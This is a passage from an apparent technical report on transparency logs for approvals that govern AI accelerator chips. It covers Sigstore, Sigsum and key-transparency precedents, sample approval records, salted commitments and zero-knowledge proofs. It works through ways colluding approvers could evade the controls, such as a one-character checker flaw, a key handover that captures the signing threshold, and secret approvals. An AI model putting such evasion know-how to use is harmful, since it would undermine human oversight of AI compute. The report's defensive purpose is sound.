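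A plain log would be a poor directory, because Bob would have to read backwards through everyone's changes to find Alice's current key. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares Signal's solution to a ledger with an index. Each new ledger entry comes with a new edition of the index, which lists everyone who has appeared so far. In the simplest case, Alice has registered only once, and Bob's app starts by asking for the index edition at the middle of the ledger. If it lists Alice, her entry is at that point or earlier, and if not, it is later. By halving the range each time, the app can find her among a billion entries in about 30 steps. Alice's app follows the same path when it looks up her own key, so it checks the records that Bob relied on.

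The server supplies hashes to prove each step, and outside auditors check that each new index keeps all the old data and changes one entry. The auditors can't see phone numbers or usernames, because Signal first obscures them cryptographically. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that audits the system without pay, reports that the app requires signatures less than a week old from three auditors (Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Signal itself). A malicious server could therefore show someone a false history for at most a week before the app displayed a warning.

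Auditors cannot tell whether a key is the right one, but Alice's app can compare it with the keys her devices created. Bob's app cannot distinguish a false key from a new one created because Alice got a new phone. If an attacker takes over Alice's whole account, the log will record the attacker's key as hers. People who know a contact only by username also cannot use Signal's automatic check.

Most of this would be unnecessary for approvals. The index is there because no phone can download billions of entries, and the cryptography hides names because users have a right to privacy. An index can also provide a short proof that an entry is absent, which a device might use to check that nobody has replaced its current approval. Short expiry dates are a simpler way to limit how long a device uses a replaced approval, so the index would be worth adding only if devices had to learn about replacements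 within days.

### Sigstore

Sigstore is a free signing service for software publishers, and it has run a public log since early 2021, according to Sigstore's announcement of its stable release. Looking after a signing key for years is difficult, and publishers often lose keys or leak them. In its usual mode, Sigstore avoids long-lived keys:

1. The publisher logs in with an account they already have, such as an email account.
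2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account.
3. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in its log, Rekor.
4. The publisher throws the key away. Users later check the file against the signature, the account name and the proof of logging.

Because the key no longer exists, an attacker can't steal it and has to take over the account or trick the login system instead. The account's owner can detect this by watching Rekor for signatures they did not make. Sigstore reports that package repositories for Mac software, Python and Java adopted it between May 2024 and January 2025.

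Nvidia's AICR software project found monitoring Rekor harder than signing with it. The project wanted to search the log for misuse of its release identity. The original version of Rekor had no suitable search for that kind of identity, so the project would have had to read every entry. Nvidia's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that this scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Rekor v2 stores its entries in static tiles and starts a new log each year. Reading it is about a hundred times faster, and one process can keep up.

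Sigstore first planned to move everyone to the new version (*Rekor v2 GA*), but has since decided to keep the old one as the default for the foreseeable future. The new version breaks some existing software, and a coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will break more, so the project wants to avoid disrupting users twice. Publishers can opt in to v2, as AICR did. Sigstore also offers a searchable copy of the old log, but anyone who uses it has to trust that the copy is complete. The default log is therefore public, but monitoring it directly is impractical for at least some publishers.

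Sigstore is also the closest thing to a public log for AI models. In an experiment, Kaggle, a site where people share models, signed models automatically as users uploaded them. It tied each signature to the uploader's account and logged every signing, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Nvidia now uses the same standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, to sign all the models in its own catalogue.

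A signed model may not be in any public log. OpenSSF (2025) describes a standard that also accepts private certificates and ordinary keys, so that companies can keep their existing arrangements. Even a signature logged in Rekor is only a claim that a particular account signed particular files. It does not cover how the model behaves or whether a chip should run it.

### Sigsum

Sigsum does less than any of the other systems, on purpose. It records that a certain key signed a certain hash. The signed file stays elsewhere, and so does any description of it. Möller, in a one-page summary of the design, gives the contents of an entry, which add up to 128 bytes:

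- the hash of what the signer signed (32 bytes)
- the hash of the signer's public key (32 bytes)
- the signature (64 bytes)

A Sigsum signer submits the hash, waits until the log has added it and witnesses have cosigned a checkpoint, and then distributes the file with the proof of logging. Sigsum never issues promises to log an entry later.

Sigsum's design assumes an attacker who controls the signer's key, the signer's distribution system, the log and its key, and a few of the witnesses. Such an attacker may still get users to accept a malicious file, but the signature on it has to appear in the public log. Sigsum's early design document explicitly includes signers who are forced to sign malicious data. It cites the San Bernardino case of 2016, in which the FBI wanted Apple to produce a special version of its software to help unlock one dead suspect's iPhone. That request was public, but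 a secret one would look much like a covert approval for a few thousand AI chips.

Sigsum is still small, but the project has declared its log protocol stable. The cryptography tool age and GNU inetutils publish Sigsum proofs for their releases. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, February 2026) describes the project's first standard policy for real use. A policy is a file that defines which logs and witnesses a user trusts, and this one lists two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness.

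### Which design suits approvals

For the example fleet, the best starting point is probably a small signature log like Sigsum's, with the full text of every approval published beside it. The five approvers act as a single authority, so there aren't hundreds of issuers to coordinate, and there are few enough approvals that the log can be slow and anyone can read all of it.

Building such a log would take little work. Valsorda used existing tools to add one to a small directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code, and a small codebase is also easier to audit.

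Sigsum would need adapting. Each entry holds one signature, but an approval needs three, so the fleet would have to log three entries per approval or use a format that holds all three. Even at three entries each, ten years of approvals would come to only 1,500 entries and 192 kilobytes, so size is not an obstacle. The shortage of independent witnesses is more serious, because the fleet's rules require seven and Sigsum's standard policy has three with a common owner.

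Sigsum also leaves the text out of its log and records only a hash. A developer can still detect misuse of their own key, because any hash they don't recognize is a warning. Approvers could detect stolen approval keys the same way. But if the approvers were coerced or are colluding, someone else has to raise the alarm, and that person can't tell from the hash what was approved without the full specification. The text could be published in the log itself, as short entries are in Go's database, or on several independent sites, where anyone could check it against the hash.

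Having the text only partly solves the problem, because the claim in an approval is much harder to check than the claims in existing logs. A site owner can recognize a false certificate at a glance, but experts may disagree about whether a specification is safe even after reading it closely.

Existing chips are also poorly suited to transparency logs, since they check ordinary signatures but don't check logs. In June 2026, Sigsum released a partial remedy called sign-if-logged. It runs on a small security device that holds a signing key and signs only data that is already in a log. If approvers kept their keys in such devices, every ordinary signature from those keys would imply a log entry, and the chips would need no changes. This should stop an intruder who takes over an approver's computer from signing unlogged data. It is weaker against colluding approvers, because a chip can't check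 whether a public key belongs to one of these devices or to an ordinary laptop.

The fleet also has no obvious arbiter to act on evidence of misconduct. When DigiNotar's false certificates were discovered, browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A monitor who caught three approvers secretly granting an approval could publish the evidence, but if approvers also vote on their own replacements, as in the flexHEG design, the same three could keep their places.

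## Deciding what each approval record must contain

An approval log for AI chips has to record everything that can change what a device accepts, not just specifications, because an attacker will otherwise exploit whatever the log leaves out. Sigsum's early design document similarly states that the system is secure only if a monitor can discover every signed hash that a user would accept.

WhatsApp sends some AI requests to servers whose hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software they run. The user's phone checks the measurement before sending any messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The servers loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used the file to load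 malicious code without failing the phone's check. The measurement also left out the tables describing the server's hardware, and a false table could have given an attacker access to protected memory. Meta fixed both flaws.

The auditors advise measuring every piece of data or treating it as hostile. For an AI chip, this means either logging an input or making sure that it cannot affect what the chip accepts. The second option sometimes takes less work. Meta now rejects any configuration file containing unusual characters or settings known to be dangerous.

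### What has to be logged

| Item | What an unlogged change could do |
|---|---|
| Specification | Allow something that the public version forbids |
| Definitions and parameter files | Redefine "training run", or raise a limit a thousandfold, while the specification stays the same |
| Checker, including any settings that switch parts of it off | Accept false proofs |
| Compiler and build recipe | Add a flaw that is not in the checker's source code |
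| Device firmware and time source | Skip the checks, or make an expired approval look current |
| Approvers' keys and thresholds | Let different people, or fewer people, sign the next approval |
| Licences and extensions | Keep old rules in force after their public expiry date |
| Revocations | Disable some owners' chips, or let a withdrawn checker keep running |
| Trusted logs and witnesses | Send devices to a private log that nobody else reads |
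| The logging requirement | Turn it off |

Parameter files are easy to overlook, but changes to them need logging at least as much as other changes do. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting a smaller majority approve parameter changes, which would save time but also make them the easiest changes to abuse.

Software often keeps its lists of trusted keys and logs in separate files. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* describes options that let users receive new keys, or switch to a new log, without updating their signing tool. This is convenient, but anyone who can replace those files can direct users to different keys or logs. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, notes that Firefox's public source history contains the list of certificate logs used in each version. Chip owners would need at least a similar public history of the lists their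 chips rely on.

The last row of the table comes from *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, Rosenberg's proposal for logging the code of websites. Rosenberg considers an attacker who takes over a site, turns logging off, serves malicious code and then turns logging on again. When a site leaves the system, a dated marker would replace its entry in the public record, so its owner can find out later. Browsers would also carry a list of participating sites, which Rosenberg wants published just as openly.

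Meta's published list of what it logs for WhatsApp is about as thorough as deployed systems get. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) lists twelve categories, including system software, AI models, prompts, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics. Cloudflare keeps the log as a simple signed list, not a Merkle tree. Meta issues a new list of revoked items every three hours, and each list expires after 24 hours, so a server can hide a revocation for about a day at most.

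If each of the example fleet's 100,000 accelerators needed its own licence every 90 days, the log would gain about 400,000 entries a year, and the 50 approvals that people ought to read would be hard to find. Rosenberg similarly argues that a log is useless if a website publishes 100,000 versions of itself at every update, because an auditor would have to read them all. One licence covering the whole fleet would avoid this problem.

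### A complete sample record

An approval record can prevent mix-and-match attacks by listing the full configuration every time, even if only one line has changed. Giving each item its own record would be simpler, but an attacker could then combine items that the approvers never meant to go together, such as a current specification and an old checker with a known flaw. The term "mix-and-match attack" comes from The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates. *Roles and metadata* explains that the framework defends against this attack with a signed file that lists the current version of everything else.

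Here is a record for the example fleet, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
record number      212
previous record    sha256 7c1e...04a9
request            241
devices            all 100,000
valid              1 March to 30 May 2031
change             parameters: compute limit raised
specification      v14   sha256 3f9a...b210
definitions        v9    sha256 81d4...66ce
parameters         v31   sha256 e07b...195d
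checker source     v6    sha256 5ac2...f83e
checker program    v6    sha256 b96d...02a7
build recipe       v4    sha256 1e58...c9f0
checker tests      2,140 invalid proofs, all refused
device firmware    v11   sha256 c4a0...7d31
approver keys      Alder     9d13...   held by Alder
                   Birch     27fe...   held by Birch
                   Cedar     e5b8...   held by Cedar
                   Dogwood   40c6...   held by Dogwood
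                   Elm       b17a...   held by Elm
threshold          3 of 5, for changes and extensions
log and witnesses  v3    sha256 6b92...e8f4   (5 of 7)
revokes            record 209
signed by          Alder, Birch, Dogwood
```

The record itself is under two kilobytes. The files behind the hashes sit beside the log, where anyone can download them and check that they match. (An approver can log the hash of a confidential file without publishing the file.)

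**Record number and previous record.** The approvers choose each record's number and sign it along with everything else. The log's own numbering can't reveal a missing record, because the log numbers only what it receives. If one of the approvers' numbers is missing from the log, they have either signed something they did not log or skipped a number, and they should have to explain which. Colluding approvers could avoid a gap by secretly signing a second record with a number they had already used, but they would risk exposure, because anyone who obtained both versions could prove the fraud from the signatures alone. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, which ties the approval to a single history of earlier records.

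The internet's domain name system provides a public precedent for these records. The people who look after its most important key meet in numbered ceremonies, each with a stated purpose. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides an archived video of the April 2026 ceremony and gives its time, place and two objectives, which were to sign a key for the third quarter and destroy two old security devices. Because the ceremonies are numbered, people would notice if one were missing from the list.

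**Request, devices, validity and change.** The request number can be used to trace who asked for the approval. The device line shows whether the approval singles anyone out, for example by covering only the 2,000 chips in one data centre. The dates show that the approval lasts 90 days. The change line is the approvers' summary, included for convenience. Readers should compare the hashes with those in record 211 rather than rely on it.

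**Specification to device firmware.** These lines specify the rules and the programs that apply them. The three checker lines and the build recipe are listed separately because each exposes a different kind of tampering.

The **keys, threshold, log and witnesses** lines show who can sign the next approval and whose signatures a device will accept as evidence of logging. Every record repeats these lines in full, so a monitor can see how signing power is divided among the approvers without reconstructing it from years of changes.

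**Revokes and signed by.** Record 212 withdraws record 209, which would otherwise have stayed valid until it expired. The last line names the three approvers who signed, and their separate signatures accompany the record. Some signature schemes merge everyone's contribution into one short signature that does not reveal who took part. These would save a little space but are a poor choice here, because people can blame a particular approver only if the log's published data shows who signed.

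### A bad checker behind an unchanged specification

Suppose three approvers want to let one data centre run forbidden workloads. Changing the specification would attract attention, so they change the checker.

A proof is a list of lines, and the checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones. In checker v7, someone has changed "earlier than this line" to "no later than this line", a one-character change in many programming languages (< to <=). A line can now count as evidence for itself, so any statement can be proved in a few lines, including the statement that a forbidden program meets the specification.

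A log that recorded only specifications would show nothing unusual, because the specification in record 213 is still v14. In the full record, the checker source line has a new hash, so a monitor can download both versions, compare them and find the altered character. This takes minutes if the checker is a few hundred lines long, but understanding why the character matters requires someone who knows about proof checkers.

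The checker tests line gives a second chance to catch it. Trail of Bits found that negative testing, which means feeding a system bad inputs to see whether it refuses them, would have revealed many of WhatsApp's problems. For a checker, the bad inputs are invalid proofs, including one with a line that cites itself. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents, proposes a format for publishing such results. The format lists every attack attempted, the exact error returned and any attack that unexpectedly succeeded. Anyone can repeat the tests on the published checker, so the approvers could not hide false results for long. However, they could design a flaw that the public tests miss.

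The conspirators might instead tamper with the finished program. Then the checker program line changes while the source and the recipe stay the same, which should never happen in an honest build.

A good check can also be switched off. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested the service that handles some AI requests from Apple devices. Apple's published source code checks the signature on a token that the device sends to show it may use the service. When the researchers replaced that signature with zeros, the live service still processed the request, so the check was apparently inactive. Users still needed a second, valid token, so the flaw did not open the service to everyone. A checker for AI chips should have no setting that turns its checks off, or that setting should be among the logged parameters.

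Finally, something other than the checker has to report which checker is running. WhatsApp's system originally relied on the servers' firmware to report its own security patch level, so compromised firmware could have reported a false one. Meta now takes the level from a certificate signed by the chip's manufacturer.

### Programs that anyone can rebuild

A compiler turns a checker's source code into the program that the device runs. Readers can study the source, but someone has to show that the program was compiled from it.

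Compiling the source again and comparing the results often fails, even when everybody is honest. Compilers may insert the time of the build or the name of a folder, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions. A *reproducible build* removes these differences. The build recipe fixes the exact compiler, its settings, the order of the files and a pretend date, so that everyone who follows it gets an identical program. To verify record 212, a monitor would:

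1. Download the checker's source and the recipe, and check both against the hashes in the record.
2. Follow the recipe on a machine with no network connection.
3. Hash the resulting program and compare it with the checker program line.

Without a reproducible build, the logged hash proves only that every device relying on the record uses the same file. This still prevents anyone from secretly giving one data centre a different version. But the file may contain a flaw that affects all 100,000 accelerators and that the published source would not reveal. For its service, Apple releases the programs its servers run and part of the source, but Dittmar and colleagues report that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. The researchers had to reverse-engineer the software on users' own devices to find out how it behaved. Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds for WhatsApp's servers, but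 Trail of Bits reports that full reproducibility remains difficult.

A small checker should be much easier to rebuild than a server's whole operating system. The firmware beneath the checker, which checks signatures and keeps time, will probably be larger and harder to rebuild.

If someone has tampered with the compiler, everyone who follows the recipe will reproduce the same flaw, and all the hashes will match. Logging the compiler's hash at least lets investigators find every affected approval later. A monitor can also build the checker with an unrelated compiler. The two programs' bytes will differ, but they should accept and refuse exactly the same proofs. None of this works for a checker built as a circuit, because nobody can recompile a chip and compare it with the one in the data centre.

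### A key change that hands over the threshold

The second evasion is a public change of keys that looks routine. Cedar and Dogwood decide that looking after a signing key is too much trouble and pay a security company to do it. Alder, Birch and Elm sign record 226, which replaces the two old keys with new ones. The threshold is still three of five, but Birch owns the security company, so it now controls three keys and can approve anything alone. Every later approval will still carry three valid signatures, apparently from separate institutions.

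If the record listed only keys, monitors would see only that two had changed. They can spot the problem from the "held by" column, provided that it names the ultimate owner, because Birch then appears three times. Every record should also list all five keys, because changes may be spread across records. If Cedar had changed its key in record 190 and Dogwood in record 226, each change would have looked minor by itself.

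Birch might falsely list Cedar as the holder of a new key. Cedar could recognise that as false, so each approver should publicly confirm every change to its own key on a website that the other approvers do not control. The column can't help if Cedar secretly gives its key to Birch and still claims to hold it.

Sigsum's designers left it to a separate project to decide who holds which key. Sigstore's arrangements are a reasonable model. According to its documentation, Sigstore has five keyholders and a default threshold of three, the same numbers as the example fleet. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes how Sigstore picked people from different companies and regions, who were to create their keys on a live stream and publish them where viewers could check them.

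A theft in 2026 shows how quickly a new set of signers can be compromised. Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, let any two of its five council members make administrative changes that took effect immediately, according to the security firm BlockSec. Around 27 March, it replaced four of the five. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* reports that an attacker had already gained effective control of the old council, and by 30 March had obtained enough signing authority to control the new one too. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the attacker took about $280 million on 1 April. The change of signers was visible because Drift ran on a public blockchain, but a list of new keys could not show that one attacker had authority over two of them.

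The attacker also used a feature that keeps a signed instruction valid until someone submits it, and so was able to obtain one signature days before the theft. In the sample format, approvers sign the record number and the hash of the previous record, so a signature obtained in advance is valid at only one position in the sequence.

### Requests and refusals

The discussion so far covers only signed approvals, but a government could do as much damage by ordering approvers not to sign. If three of five approvers must sign, three refusals are enough to block an urgent repair or let a rival's chips run out of valid approvals after 90 days. A log of approvals would not record the refusals, and the chips' owners could not tell a refusal from a delay.

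Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, drafts a solution to a related problem, which is how an AI company could show that its system really refuses harmful requests. The system records each request before it starts to evaluate it. Later it records exactly one outcome, which is a refusal, a result or an error, and links it to the request. The totals must therefore match:

requests = refusals + results + errors

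A request with no outcome is either still in progress or a sign that something is missing. The draft is one person's proposal and lists no outside implementations.

Of 60 requests for the fleet in a year, the approvers might grant 50 and refuse seven, the applicants might withdraw one, and two might still be open. Each refusal would list the approvers who declined and their reasons. Each request would also have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, so that anyone could see if the approvers failed to answer in time.

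Kamimura's scheme cannot detect a request that the system never recorded. It suits approvals better, because the applicant can submit the request directly to the log instead of trusting the approvers to do so. An open log might attract junk requests. Sigsum's early design dealt with these by requiring every submitter to control an internet domain, so that the log could limit how much each domain sent.

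The log would still not reveal why an approver refused, because an approver acting under a secret order might give a false reason, or a vague one such as "further review needed". But each refusal would have a name and a date, so outsiders could ask why, for example, three approvers in one country had all refused the same repair in the same week.

Secret demands *for* an approval are harder to record, since whoever makes the demand won't log it. An approver who refuses could log the refusal, if the law allows, and the log would then contain a refusal with no matching request.

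## Logging approvals whose contents must stay confidential

Publishing an approval can do harm. Publishing an urgent repair to the checker would reveal the flaw to attackers before every chip had the fix. A specification that forbids the design of certain toxins may have to define them, and someone could use the definitions to choose which toxins to make. A parameter file might reveal the design of a company's unreleased model, and an army may not want rivals to know which chips it is using or what for.

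These secrets need to be kept for different lengths of time. A repair is safe to publish once the chips have installed it, perhaps after two weeks, while the toxin definitions might stay dangerous for decades. Approvers can also give any of these reasons to hide a harmful approval, and outsiders cannot check whether the reason is true without seeing the approval.

The approvers could leave a secret approval out of the log, log only a hash of it, prove selected facts about it, show it to inspectors, or publish it after a delay. These options are listed roughly from least to most revealing.

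### Leaving approvals out of the log

For years, web certificates could be left out of the logs. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, let customers opt out if a domain name had to stay secret for branding, privacy or network security (DigiCert, 2026). Browsers showed a warning for unlogged certificates, so they mainly suited other software. DigiCert ended the opt-out on 1 June 2026, two weeks before Chrome's deadline for authorities to log every public certificate.

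Engineers had earlier drafted a compromise in which the log would show only part of a name, such as ?.example.com in place of merger.example.com, but it never became a standard. One difficulty is that the owner of example.com cannot easily tell from a redacted entry whether it or a thief ordered the certificate. A wildcard certificate still gives a site some privacy because it covers every name under example.com without listing any, but anyone who steals the certificate's key can impersonate all of them. A vaguely worded approval for AI chips would have the same defect, because the wording that hides the details would also permit more.

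DigiCert now directs customers who need secrecy to private certificates, which work only on machines set up to trust a private authority. The equivalent for chips is a separate fleet with its own approvers and keys, and armed forces would probably insist on one. Outsiders would learn nothing about its approvals, but they would not work on the 100,000 accelerators in the public fleet.

### Hiding an approval behind a salted hash

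Logging only an approval's hash shows that the approval exists, when it entered the log and who signed it. But the hash alone may not keep the contents secret, because anyone can guess the contents, hash the guess and compare the two hashes.

Suppose the approvers secretly raise the compute limit for one data centre and log the hash of the new parameter file. The previous file is public, so a rival knows the format. Only three things are likely to have changed, which are the data centre (40 possibilities), the start date (90) and the limit (200 round numbers). That makes 720,000 candidates, and a laptop that hashes a million short files a second can try them all in under a second. With invented hashes, the search looks like this:

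```
hash in the log                                     8d05...e3c7

candidate 1         site 1    1 June     1.0 × 10²⁶  f2a9...107b
candidate 2         site 1    1 June     1.1 × 10²⁶  36cc...98d0
...
candidate 411,207   site 23   16 August  1.6 × 10²⁶  8d05...e3c7
```

The last hash matches, so the rival now knows the whole file.

The approvers can prevent this by adding a *salt*, a random number, to the file before hashing it. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts for each candidate. The salted hash is a *commitment*, which fixes the hidden content so that people can check it later. To open the commitment, the approvers publish the file and the salt, and anyone can hash the two together and compare the result with the log. The approvers cannot substitute a more innocent-looking file, because they would need to find a second file and salt with the same hash.

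Every commitment needs a fresh salt. If the approvers used the same salt for every file, identical files would have identical hashes, and anyone who learned the salt when one commitment was opened could use it to guess the contents of the others. Sigsum's early design does not describe a salt, so approvers using such a log would have to add one to each file themselves.

Chips that rely on a secret approval need both the file and the salt to check that the approval matches its log entry. If an employee at the data centre leaks both, outsiders can run the same check, so the approvers cannot dismiss the leak as a forgery.

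### How key directories hide names

Random salts do not work well for a messaging directory, because Bob's app has to find Alice's entry from her phone number alone. Ordinary hashes would not hide the phone numbers, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and the same laptop could hash them all in under three hours.

WhatsApp and Signal instead use a *verifiable random function*, which works like a hash function with a secret key that only the server has. The server turns Alice's number into a random-looking position in the directory and supplies a short proof that the position is correct. Bob's app checks the proof with the server's public key. An outsider who downloads the directory can't test guesses without asking the server about each number, and the server can limit how many queries it answers. The company still knows all the names. But the server can't give Alice one position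 when Bob asks and another when Carol does, because only one position has a valid proof.

Approvals have no names to look up, so salts are enough for most of them. A verifiable random function might help with the list of data centres that a secret approval covers. Each owner could ask about its own site and get a proof that the site is or isn't on the list, without learning about other owners' sites. This would let an owner find out if the approvers had secretly throttled its chips.

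Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) worked on a similar problem with the secret lists of illegal images that a service might compare with users' private files. Their protocols let outside groups certify the list. The protocols can also prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, and they eventually notify users whose files matched by mistake.

### AUDIT and sealed court orders

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a hidden document has some property without revealing anything else about it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes AUDIT, a system that combines such proofs with a public log to make American surveillance orders accountable.

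These orders let law enforcement obtain people's data from technology companies. In 2016, Google received 27,850 such requests from US agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders and forbid companies to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so secrecy that was meant to be temporary becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each one. AUDIT goes further:

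1. The judge posts a salted commitment to the order, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and a proof that the data stays within the order.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the first commitment.

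A proof that a request matches one particular order reveals which judge authorised it. AUDIT can hide the judge's identity by proving only that the request matches one of a large group of orders, such as all those from the past month.

The proofs needed only modest computing resources, even in 2018. Each proof was 287 bytes. Making one on a 16-core computer took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second when it hid which of a thousand orders it referred to. The files needed to make all the types of proof came to about a gigabyte. The setup is awkward because it uses random numbers that somebody must then destroy, since anyone who kept them could "prove" false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the numbers jointly, so that only one of them has to be honest to prevent this. For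 AI chips, rival states could each take part in generating the numbers.

AUDIT also produces totals without revealing anyone's individual figure. Suppose Alder has received four secret government demands and Birch two. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares whose sum ends in the right two digits, and sends one share to each of three servers:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
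|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 37 | 81 | 86 | 204 | 04 |
| Birch | 15 | 60 | 27 | 102 | 02 |
| Both | 52 | 141 | 113 | 306 | 06 |

Each server publishes only its own total, and together the three totals show that there were six demands. No server learns either approver's number unless all three collude. In AUDIT's tests, twelve servers added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds. Questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders took much longer, up to tens of minutes. The fleet's five approvers could publish a total this way if their governments allowed it, but any four of them could work out the fifth's number by subtracting their own from the total.

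Frankle and colleagues assume that judges post their orders honestly. An agency and a company that colluded could post nothing, and a judge might notice the missing records only if the data became evidence at a trial, which some data never does. Chips that refuse unlogged approvals would apply a stricter check every time. But approvers would take the judges' place, so the scheme would assume the honesty of the people an approval log is supposed to check. AUDIT's proofs could show that a data centre stayed within a secret approval, but not that the approvers should have signed it.

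MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges. The later work described below has mainly extended the kinds of facts people can prove about hidden documents.

### Secret rules and a public minimum

In AUDIT, the law is public and only the cases are secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) considered the harder case where the rules are secret too. They were responding to the growth of classified law in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that a government can still be publicly accountable by keeping committed records and proving that they comply with its rules, without revealing either. The design prevents back-dating, so officials cannot invent a record afterwards, and it makes them account for any deletion.

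This would stop officials from breaking their own secret rules unnoticed, but the public still could not tell whether the rules were any good. The gap is serious for AI chips, because a valid zero-knowledge proof of compliance is worthless if the hidden specification permits everything.

One way to narrow the gap is a public minimum rule. The approvers keep the specification secret but prove that it never permits anything the public rule forbids. As a toy example, take a specification that covers only eight actions, numbered 0 to 7:

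```
action                       0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
hidden table (1 = allowed)   0  1  1  0  0  1  0  0
public rule forbids                            x  x
```

The approvers find a polynomial whose values at 0 to 7 are the numbers in the hidden table, and log a commitment to it. With a suitable kind of commitment, they can prove that the polynomial equals 0 at 6 and 7 without revealing its other values. The proof is the same size whether the table covers eight actions or a million.

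*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) makes a related use of polynomial commitments to prove that a secret system meets a public specification. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded the work. The paper's general method can handle systems with about 4,000 possible states within two hours. A second method, for systems written as simple linear rules over whole numbers, handled one with about two million states, taking 25 minutes to make the proof and three to check it. The test systems were network protocols and a scheduler, and the second method ran out of memory on the five-process version of the scheduler. A realistic specification for AI programs would probably be well beyond either method. Using them to hide the specification instead of the system is also an extrapolation.

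Most other research hides the proof and leaves the statement public. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) let someone show that they have a proof of a public theorem, written for the proof assistant Lean, without revealing the proof. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, do the same for proofs that a set of logical conditions contradict one another. This form suits a minimum rule, because "the specification allows this action" and "the public rule forbids it" should never both be true. But the conditions are public in their system, so using it unmodified would expose the specification. On test problems from a 2002 competition, their method certified about 62% more than its predecessor, which ran out of memory on more than half of them.

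A zero-knowledge proof can also be valid even if the underlying data is faulty. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system in which an AI developer commits to its training data and model, then answers auditors' questions with zero-knowledge proofs. The system does not protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to it.

A simpler solution may work for the example fleet without new cryptography. Each chip could require proof that a program meets both the secret specification and the public minimum rule. Approvers could then use a secret specification to add restrictions, but not to remove the public ones. Program authors would have more to prove, though not much more if the specification already implied the rule.

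The same idea might work for secret repairs to the checker. Until the new source code is public, each chip could run both the old checker and the new one, and act only if both accept the proof. A secret checker could then make chips refuse more proofs but not accept more. The approvers could still use a secret checker to throttle a rival's chips, but the rival could publish its copy of the approval. Repairs to the firmware beneath the checkers would need a different safeguard, because faulty firmware could bypass both.

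### Showing the contents to inspectors

Inspectors can judge whether a secret specification is sensible, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot do. The approvers would give the file and salt to a few inspectors named in the log. Each inspector would check that the file and salt match the commitment, read the file, and sign a public statement that they had done so. If the fleet had five inspectors and its chips required statements from three, the chips would reject any approval with fewer.

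There are few precedents. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* mentions an outside observer who monitors the checks on new servers before they go into service, but that observer does not review secret software.

The approvers could let an inspector read part of an approval without seeing the rest. They would salt and hash each line separately, combine the hashes in a small Merkle tree, and log its root. To reveal one line later, such as the list of devices, they would give the inspector that line, its salt, and an inclusion proof. A specialist in toxins could read the definitions without learning which company's chips they applied to. Each line needs its own salt because a single line is even easier to guess than a whole file.

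Inspectors, like approvers, can be bribed, threatened or silenced. They add the most protection if they live in countries that the approvers' governments cannot pressure, ideally a rival state. But an army would be least willing to show its approvals to those inspectors.

### Publishing late

Apple initially logs only a hash of the software on its AI servers. It promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging, or once the relevant updates are available, whichever comes first. Apple can therefore repair a flaw without immediately showing attackers what it was, and researchers know they will eventually see the software.

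A 90-day deadline would be too long for the example fleet, because its approvals last only 90 days and a harmful one could expire before anyone could read it. For an approval covering 2,000 accelerators, a 14-day deadline would cut use under unseen rules from 4.3 million accelerator-hours to 672,000.

Approvers may also miss the deadline, as Judge Smith's courts did. A log that gives each commitment an opening date lets anyone list the overdue ones, but embarrassment may not be enough to get them opened. The fleet's rules could make the next approval invalid unless its log entry contains the file and salt for every commitment that is due. A chip could check this with one hash for each opened file. Approvers who refused to open a commitment could then approve nothing else, and within 90 days every current approval would run out. This would put a lot of pressure on them, but it would also punish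 every innocent owner. Approvers could also claim to have lost a salt, so the inspectors should keep copies.

### What outsiders can still work out

A commitment hides a file's contents but not when the commitment was logged. If a secret approval appears the day after a researcher privately reports a flaw, the researcher can guess what it is for. Frankle and colleagues worry that in a quiet district, a criminal gang could take warning just from seeing that a certain judge had approved surveillance. They suggest letting a higher court post the commitment, or using signatures that show only that some judge in a group signed. Neither suits approvals for AI chips, because the public needs to know exactly who signed. Holding secret entries until the first of each month would blur their timing, but urgent repairs can't be delayed that long.

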